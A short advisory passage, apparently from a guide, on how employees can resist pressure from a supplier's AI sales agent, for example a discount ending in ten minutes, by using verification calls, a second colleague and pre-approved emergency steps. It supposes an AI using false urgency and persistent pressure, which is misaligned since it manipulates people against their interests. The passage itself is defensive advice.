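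If a real supplier's AI offers a discount that ends in ten minutes, calling the supplier will only confirm that the offer exists. The employee also needs her own note of what the company wants and how much it should pay, and a colleague who hasn't heard the sales pitch. If it's true, she can also tell the AI that she isn't authorized to agree alone. That gives it less reason to keep pressing her, though it may start asking for the colleague.

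An exception for urgent cases would undo most of these rules, because anyone who wants to get round them will claim urgency. The company can instead decide in advance which easily reversed steps an employee may take alone in an emergency. She could block a suspicious payment at once without asking anyone, but she would still need the phone call and the colleague to send a payment.
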